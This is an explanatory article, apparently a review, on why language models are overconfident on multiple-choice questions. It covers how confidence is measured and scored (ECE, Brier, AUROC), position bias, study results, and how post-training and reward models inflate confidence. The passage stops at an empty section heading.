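# Overconfidence of language models on multiple-choice questions, and conformal prediction as a remedy

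## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question and how its confidence is measured

A language model's overconfidence is the amount by which its average confidence in its answers exceeds the share of those answers that are right. If a model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90% and gets 70% of them right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers study the problem mostly on multiple-choice questions, which are easy to grade because each has a short list of options and one agreed answer. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a sample of questions with known answers to turn a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance. The set may hold one option or several, and its size can be used to decide whether the model answers or a person takes over. Because the method does not retrain the model,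 it may only limit the harm from overconfidence rather than repair it. Which of these it does depends partly on how confidence is defined, and there is more than one possible definition.

### From a question to a letter

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to 14 chat models. Each prompt contained an instruction to reply with a letter only, the question, four labelled options, and a closing cue such as "Answer:". One question was how nitrogen can return to the lithosphere (the Earth's rocky outer layer) directly from the atmosphere. The options were A, lightning (the correct answer); B, cellular respiration; C, air pollution; and D, condensation.

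The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Four of those tokens matter here. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that A scores 4.0, B 1.0, C 2.5 and D 1.5. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}}$$

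where $z_k$ is the raw score of letter $k$. The result is 74% for A, 4% for B, 16% for C and 6% for D. The answer is the letter with the largest probability, so the model answers A, with a confidence of 74%.

The measured confidence depends on which tokens the softmax covers. Plaut and colleagues ran it over the whole vocabulary, while Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, divided the probability among the four letters only, as above. If the letters together have 90% of the probability and tokens like "The" have the rest, the confidence in A is 66% by the first method and 74% by the second. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* and found that this choice alone changed their measure of miscalibration by 0.149 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

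### Three readings of confidence

The 74% is a token probability. Computing it takes almost no extra work once the model has answered, but reading it requires access to the model's scores, which vendors have been withdrawing. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, for at most five tokens. On a ten-option test, the probabilities of at least five letters would then be missing. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning may already have named the answer, and the probability of the final letter then mostly reflects copying.

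Asking the model in the prompt to state a percentage avoids the access problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability for every option and, when the numbers did not add up to one, divided each by their sum. The replies can be crude, as Terranova and colleagues found when models tended to give multiples of five. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that under one phrasing, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave a readable number in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of five test sets.

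The remaining way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and count how often the most frequent answer comes up. If $n_k$ of $N$ samples give option $k$, the confidence is $\max_k n_k / N$. With ten samples, this share can only be a multiple of 10%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this coarseness as one reason not to interpret the share directly as a probability.

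The measures of confidence can easily differ on the nitrogen question. The model gives A a probability of 74%, so if it samples from its unaltered probabilities, about seven replies in ten will be A. Many systems, however, sample at a lower "temperature", which means dividing the raw scores by a number below one before the softmax. This raises the probability of the highest-scoring option. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of A rises to 94%, and nine or ten replies in ten will be A. If nine are, confidence measured by agreement is 90%. Asked for a percentage, the same model might write 95%.

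Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token probability for five small models on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic subjects. Stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher. Token probability also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Their answers were mostly free text of several tokens, so the probability of a single letter after a fixed list of options may well change less.

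Studies have not settled which measure of confidence is most trustworthy. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that token probability was the most accurate measure on four-option questions and the stated percentage the least. Hsiao, who used GPT models to grade texts rather than to answer questions, found that on the newer models stated confidence held up better than a token-based score as the grading became more subjective. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the measures on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples tracked correctness best by one metric and stated confidence did by another, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was better. A confidence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

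### Calibration, and how to score it

Whichever reading one takes, calibration means agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. It is a property of many answers together, never of one. For $n$ questions, let $c_i$ be the confidence in the chosen answer to question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

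$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

when the difference is positive; a negative value means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues took this definition from psychology, where it has long served for people.

An average over all questions can hide errors in a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 95% confidence, of which 75 are right. Its mean confidence is 77.5%, and so is its accuracy (155 out of 200). Its average overconfidence is therefore zero, even though its confidence is 20 points too low on half the questions and 20 points too high on the other half.

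Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts the answers into $B$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

For the 200 answers this gives ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points. Because the ECE drops the sign, a value of 20 could come from a model that is overconfident in every bin or from one that is underconfident in every bin, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence next to it. The ECE also depends on the bins, and would be zero if all 200 answers were in one bin. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, score the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen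 one, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Michael and colleagues.

A model could also bring its ECE down to nearly nothing by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. The Brier score, which needs no bins, offers no such shortcut. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

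$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and on average a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities. The score for the 200 answers is 0.2138, which is a calibration term (0.0400), minus a term for how well confidence separates easier questions from harder ones (0.0006), plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall (0.1744). Nearly all the avoidable loss comes from miscalibration, but the small second term shows that the model's confidence also hardly separates easier questions from harder ones.

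### Discrimination is a separate skill

How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its level, is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of bets won:

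$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-})$$

with ties counted as half a win. A value of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The 200 answers score 0.46, slightly worse than tossing a coin, because the confident half was right less often.

Two invented models, each right on 70% of questions, show that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. The steady model, an example from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The inflated model, from Plaut and colleagues, assigns 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong.

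| | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 70% | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| Inflated model | 87% | 17 points | 31 points | 1.0 | 0.199 |

The steady model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The inflated model's confidence figures are wrong, yet a user who accepts only its answers above 85% will never accept a mistake. The two models have nearly the same Brier score, so a user couldn't identify a model's fault from that score alone.

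Any adjustment that changes confidence values but keeps their order leaves AUROC unchanged. This makes the inflated model easy to repair, given some questions with known answers, but not the steady model, whose confidence contains no information to recover. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applies this reasoning to temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores as described above, with the temperature now tuned to lower the ECE. Strictly, temperature scaling is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking when each question has two options. With four, it can reorder some questions, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other three options.

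Real models also show this split between discrimination and calibration. Among the 14 chat models Plaut and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones had clearly better AUROC (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error was not reliably related to accuracy. Discrimination is still far from perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives typical AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In its simulation at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

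### What the multiple-choice format adds

The multiple-choice format forces the model to choose. The softmax divides 100% of the probability among the options, even if all of them are nonsense. The prompt seldom includes "I don't know" as an option, and most benchmarks would score that answer zero, the same as a wrong one.

With $m$ options, a blind guess is right one time in $m$, and the largest of the $m$ probabilities cannot be below $1/m$ because they add up to one. On a four-option test, a model that knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 70%. To be calibrated, it should report 100% confidence on the questions it knows and 25% on those it guesses. Terranova and colleagues found that models sometimes state a confidence below 25% on four-option questions, which makes no sense for an answer the model picked as the best.

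A model may also favour a letter, say because "A" is a common token in English, or a position, such as the last option listed, regardless of the question. If one of the 4.0 points for "A, lightning" came from the letter, swapping lightning with air pollution at C would lower lightning's score to 3.0 and raise air pollution's to 3.5. The model would then answer "air pollution" with 55% confidence.

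Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how the position of the right answer affects accuracy by placing it at the same letter in every question of MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. The accuracy gap between the best and worst letters reached 56.9 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For GPT-5.2, it was 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but 20.8 in Chinese. The accuracy of models that reason at length before answering barely changed with the letter. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether these models' confidence is equally steady.

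Rotating the options so that each appears once at every letter gives more information. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) did this with 41 open models and recorded how often the chosen content changed and which letters the changing answers favoured. Changes were concentrated in questions where the top two options had similar probabilities, as lightning and air pollution do once the bonus for the letter is removed. Combining the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse made answers more stable, but partly because the models chose the same wrong option each time.

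### Why a confident mistake costs more

Someone who receives an answer has to decide whether to act on it or check it first. Suppose an unnoticed mistake is ten times as bad as having to do a check. Acting without a check then makes sense only when confidence is above 90%. The person would therefore check a wrong answer given with 55% confidence, but would act on a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, which is ten times as bad.

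The confidence an AI displays affects how much people rely on it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 participants identify cities from photographs, with three choices each and advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The rate at which participants wrongly relied on the AI was 28% when it displayed 70% confidence on average, and 41% when it displayed 80%. Only 26% of the group shown the higher confidence noticed that the AI was overconfident. In a second experiment, participants got feedback on each answer and were told that the AI was overconfident. Most of them recognised the problem, and participants accepted less bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, and the final results were no better.

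## How far confidence exceeds accuracy

Language models' confidence has exceeded their accuracy by about 10 points on average, similar to the gap in the city experiment, and by much more on hard questions.

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT-o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On most of the six question sets, the models reasoned briefly, chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right. Their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The table shows averages over the eleven models, calculated from the study's results for each model, with differences taken before rounding.

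| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test, five options | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 96% | 91% | −5 |
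| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage, four options | 94% | 82% | −12 |

The unweighted average of the six rows is 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. Weighting the rows by their number of questions gives 81% and 72%. Both pairs are lower than the published 88% and 79%, but the gap is similar. Only four of the rows measure confidence in an answer picked from a list. In HaluEval the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false, and in LifeEval they named an age. On the four sets with listed options, confidence averaged 87% and accuracy 83%, so the models were overconfident by only about 5 points.

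That average combines very different results. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right at least 95% of the time. The other seven models were right on 29% to 45% of the puzzles, but their stated confidence averaged 78%, so they were overconfident by 41 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%, while GPT-o3's were 82% and 97%. These figures come from 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the study kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form.

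### Changing only the difficulty

Overconfidence that grows with difficulty and turns into underconfidence on easy questions is known in psychology as the hard-easy effect. Researchers described it in people in the 1970s. The question sets above differ in much besides difficulty, however, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A model learns a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. For a guess $k$, a margin of $r$ years, a current age $a$ and a sex $s$, it is

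$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that the person survives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of being correct was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Between the hardest and easiest questions, the actual probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46.

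The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, and ten of the eleven models were within four percentage points of that. The models therefore differed mainly in their confidence. Michael and colleagues measured the slope at which each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the actual probability of being right, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, whose stated confidence averaged 80%, had a slope of 0.996. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models.

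Some models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found strong signs of this in 22% of all answers and in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained in the answers without any such signs. But for those two models and GPT-o3, only 35 to 45 answers each were left, too few to tell how well calibrated these models would be without the tables.

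### Whether the hard-easy effect is a bias

A model can show the hard-easy effect and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy, and a model gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right. Suppose also that it correctly identifies three quarters of each kind. It will then be right on 80% of the questions it judges easy and 60% of those it judges hard, so it is perfectly calibrated if it reports these figures as its confidence. Yet its average confidence will be 65% on the hard questions, which is too high, and 75% on the easy ones, which is too low.

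When the questions are grouped by their real difficulty, the model's average confidence on the hard ones is 65% (it reports 60% three times in four and 80% the rest of the time), which is 15 points too high. On the easy ones, its average confidence is 75%, which is 15 points too low. This is regression to the mean, and Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of the effect. If they are right, a test made up mostly of hard questions can make an unbiased model look overconfident, and the 9 points depend partly on which questions the researchers chose.

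Noise of this kind cannot explain all of the results. In the example, the errors on hard and easy questions cancel, so average confidence equals average accuracy. The reasoning models came close to this on LifeEval, with 53.5% stated confidence and 54.2% accuracy, and noise may well fully explain their results. The chat models stated 66.5% confidence but were right 52.8% of the time, and noise does not account for this gap of about 14 points. LifeEval also states the margin in the prompt, so a model whose confidence barely changes with the margin is not using information in its prompt.

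Overconfidence harms a person with a hard question equally whether or not it counts as a bias. The distinction matters more for correcting it. Subtracting 9 points from every stated confidence would correct the average, but it would also increase underconfidence on the reading questions from 12 points to 21. A correction has to be fitted on questions similar to those the model will be asked.

### How the options change the picture

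Listing the possible answers can greatly reduce overconfidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gave six models 4,326 short factual questions, first without options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones in random order. The models, all now old, included GPT-4o and several with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
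|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.450 | 73% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 0.612 | 65% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.750 | 47% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.810 | 44% | 0.361 |

Chhikara describes this as the effect of adding distractors, but the options also included the right answer, which most of the models could not produce alone. The models' confidence seems to have changed little. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on mean confidence. For all six models, the sum is between roughly 77% and 86%, with or without options. Most likely, the models stated about 80% confidence in both conditions, and the options raised their accuracy towards that figure. Good calibration on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence can be trusted when it has to produce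 the answer itself.

Answer options distracted Llama 3 8B more than the larger GPT-4o, measured as a share of the questions each model had answered correctly without options. Llama got about 30% of those questions wrong when it was shown options (62 questions), compared with about 9% for GPT-4o (137 questions). Chhikara also concludes that larger models are more easily distracted, but bases this on the raw counts, which don't account for GPT-4o having answered far more questions correctly without options.

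Models also do worse when questions have more options. In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on science questions with eight options, and on versions with six, four and two. Average accuracy fell from 90% with two options to 67% with eight, partly because blind guesses succeed less often on a longer list. If the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they would have known 80% of the answers with two options and 62% with eight. The extra options must therefore also have drawn them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

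As the number of options grew from two to eight, the token probabilities of the models' chosen answers fell when those answers were right and rose when they were wrong. The fall is partly arithmetic, because the lowest possible probability for the top option drops from 50% to 12.5%. The rise runs opposite to that effect. Xu and colleagues call the combination confidence distortion, but it may occur simply because seven wrong options are more likely than one to include an option that the model rates as highly probable.

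In the paper's example, the order of the options may also have affected the answer. Llama 3 8B correctly answered that a vehicle causes air pollution when it had four options, but chose "negative feedback" when it had eight. Both answers were on both lists, but "negative feedback" moved from D to A and air pollution from B to H, so a preference for early letters could explain the change.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose splitting the options at random into smaller groups, having the model choose within each group, repeating this with different splits, and averaging the probabilities each option receives. For the eight-option questions, they used groups of four and 20 trials. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on average over three test sets, and the method doesn't need questions with known answers. The models also became more confident when right and less confident when wrong, so discrimination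 improved. They don't report ECE, so it is unclear how much calibration improved.

This method has difficulty when a group of options lacks the right answer. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked for the capital of the United States, offered only Los Angeles and Miami, and gives them probabilities of 10% and 5%. These add up to only 15%, so the softmax must cover other tokens besides the option letters.

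### Poor calibration, useful ranking

Plaut and colleagues ran nearly 600,000 prompts from five test sets on 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024. The models were mostly overconfident in their token probabilities. The researchers infer that calibration error will not shrink as models improve, because it correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.21). Fourteen models are too few to establish this. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration error may still fall substantially as accuracy rises.

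The evidence that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones is stronger. For the ten most accurate models, the AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, test set and prompt. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.855. Falcon 7B, which answered only 29% of questions correctly, averaged 0.518, barely above the chance level of 0.5. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination, though. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69% of questions correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.616. The kind of question also matters. On WinoGrande, which tests the understanding of ambiguous pronouns, the average AUROC was 0.579, although the models were about as accurate there as on the other tests.

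Someone who wants to use such a model should therefore avoid taking its probabilities at face value, but can still use them to decide which answers to accept. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstention scores zero. With calibrated confidence $p$, answering pays when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses two points, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 67%. An overconfident model that follows this rule will answer too often.

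Plaut and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing each model's threshold on 20 random questions with known answers. When a wrong answer lost two points, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer lost one point, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3, because it was right so often that abstaining rarely helped. Weak models gained the most, but largely by abstaining. With the two-point penalty, Falcon 7B went from −112.9 to −2.7, close to the zero a model would score by never answering.

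A threshold chosen using twenty questions did almost as well as one chosen using half of the whole data set, while one chosen using ten did much worse. Finding a useful threshold therefore takes few questions, but a threshold chosen this way does not guarantee any limit on how often the accepted answers will be wrong.

### Models released in 2026

Few calibration figures exist for models from the second half of 2026. Scale Labs publishes some on its leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The leaderboard uses stated confidence and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in the ECE.

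When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. In August 2025, Wikipedia's article on the test listed errors of 50 points for GPT-5, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71 for Claude Opus 4.1. A later version, with results from May 2026, lists 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47 for Claude Opus 4.7.

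After the leaderboard's September 2026 update, the top model answered 54.8% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39. The second answered 46.5% correctly, with an error of 20. Neither result is in the May list, so both models were probably added later. Scale Labs gives no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, a new entry with 46.1% accuracy.

The second model has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 46.4% of the questions, but its calibration error is 20, compared with Gemini's 51. Because both models answered the same questions with similar accuracy, difficulty alone can't explain the gap in calibration error. An error of 20 also means that the second model's average stated confidence was at most 66.5%. Evidently, a model can be much less overconfident on very hard questions than most models on the leaderboard are.

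These errors are weaker evidence about ordinary multiple-choice tests. Only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time failed it or, when it had options, did no better than chance. This filter almost inevitably makes the models used for it look overconfident, though it affects later models less. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is marked wrong. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

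## Why models are overconfident

Most of the evidence suggests that overconfidence comes from post-training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. The same model may be well calibrated after the first stage and badly calibrated after the second. Hard questions and faulty answer keys can make a model look overconfident, but they can't explain this change. In post-training, developers first train the model to imitate good replies to instructions. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded replies more likely.

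### Why a base model tends to be calibrated

During pretraining, the model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of question the text continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. A model that gives A the probability $p$ has an average loss of

$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

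The slope of this curve, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = 0.7$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.93 at $p = 0.95$. Statisticians call a score proper if the best forecast under it is the true frequency. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper.

A model might not reach the minimum loss, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason why it should come close. One can take all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a common factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to one. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model gives these responses and their actual share of the text. If there is a gap, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, and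 a network flexible enough to make such a crude adjustment should have made it by the end of training. The argument covers only one threshold, so its conclusion is weaker than a low ECE.

Early measurements fit this account. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) plotted calibration on four-option questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely after it.

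Pretraining matches a model's probabilities to the frequencies in text, so if most texts repeat the same mistake, a good predictor will give that mistake a high probability. Even a calibrated model can be wrong very often. If a calibrated base model is asked for a birthday that its training text never mentioned, it should give each date a probability of about 0.3%. Whichever date it produces will almost certainly be wrong, but 0.3% is the correct confidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that good text predictors have to produce some falsehoods of this kind, and that post-training reduces them but makes calibration worse. False answers and overconfidence are therefore separate problems and may need different explanations.

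### How reinforcement learning sharpens an answer

Suppose that on a certain kind of question A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and that a base model's probabilities match. Reinforcement learning now pays one point for each right answer. If the model answers A with probability $\pi$, its average reward is

$$R(\pi) = 0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\pi$$

If A is right 60% of the time, a model that answers in proportion, choosing A with probability $\pi = 0.6$, earns an average reward of 0.52, while one that always answers A earns 0.6. The pretraining loss is lowest when $\pi$ matches the true frequency, but the average reward keeps rising as $\pi$ increases, so every step of training pushes $\pi$ further towards 1. The trained model ends up giving A 100% and is right 60% of the time. A user who took the base model's most probable option would also have been right 60% of the time, so for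 this user the training has added 40 points of overconfidence and no accuracy.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which stops the process early. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ (on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ), the best $\pi$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \frac{0.2}{\beta}$$

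At $\beta = 0.1$, a probability of 60% becomes 92%, and one of 70% becomes 99%. Both are too high, but they keep their order, so they are still easy to correct. At $\beta = 0.02$, both exceed 99.99%, with hardly any usable difference between them. This also causes problems for prediction sets built from such probabilities.

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the usual training loss leads the reward model to score A about 0.41 higher than B. A model that maximises the score will then write A every time, even though 40% of people prefer B. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise that paper's explanation,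 training for human preference concentrates probability on the favoured answer and leads the model to ignore alternatives that may be correct.

Reinforcement learning leads to overconfidence when the reward depends on the answer and ignores the model's confidence, or when it directly favours high confidence. A different reward can avoid this. If the model also had to state a confidence $c$, and the reward subtracted the squared distance between $c$ and the outcome, the average penalty in the example would be $0.6(1-c)^2 + 0.4c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 0.6$.

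### Base models and their tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change on MMLU for six open models with both base and tuned versions. They tested each tuned version twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in the chat format, which adds markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. They used token probability as the measure of confidence.

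| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
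| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with tuning and then to 0.220 with the chat format, so the format accounts for about a sixth of the increase. Accuracy also rose, by about five points in total. Within each family, the increase was at least about twice as large for the smaller model.

These ECE values fit only the chosen answer, although the paper describes them as covering all four options. Gemma 3 4B's Brier score in the chat format is 0.416. At 58% accuracy, an average over four options whose probabilities add up to at most one could not exceed 0.36. If the figures are for the chosen answer, they suggest almost complete sharpening. A model that always gave its chosen answer 100% and was as accurate as Gemma 3 4B would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.419, and Gemma's are 0.421 and 0.416.

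But Llama 3.1 70B's ECE rose by only 0.05, so post-training need not harm calibration this much. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the post-training steps, because the tuned versions had been through all of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who attribute overconfidence to instruction tuning and synthetic training data, so reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause.

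### Rewards for sounding sure

Sharpening explains high token probabilities, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model writes "95%" when asked for a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in reward models. They took pairs of replies that people had ranked, appended a random confidence score to each, and had reward models evaluate them. The reward models consistently favoured a reply with a score from 7 to 10 over the same reply with a score from 0 to 3, even when it was the reply people had rejected.

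The same researchers used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to compare models before and after this kind of training. Stated confidence varied widely in the earlier versions, which had only been trained to imitate good replies, but was nearly always at the top of the scale in the later ones.

An experiment by Leng and colleagues strengthens the causal claim. They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones, then repeated the reinforcement learning. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, ECE was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Models trained with the same confidence prompts but the old reward model were less well calibrated, so the prompts alone don't explain the improvement.

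The other remedy leaves the reward model unchanged but adjusts its score, adding to the reward of above-average replies in proportion to the stated confidence. Because the adjustment is proportional, the arithmetic of sharpening applies again. A model that fully maximized the adjusted reward would state full confidence whenever it expected an above-average score and zero confidence otherwise. The remedy still lowered ECE, perhaps because training stops long before that point.

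The source of the reward models' preference is less clear. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model on replies with different openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure it's" scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. In the human rankings behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. People seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty. But half a percentage point is a small difference, and writers may hedge more when their answers are worse, in which case the raters may have been rejecting the answers rather than the hedges.

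### An answer the model takes for its own

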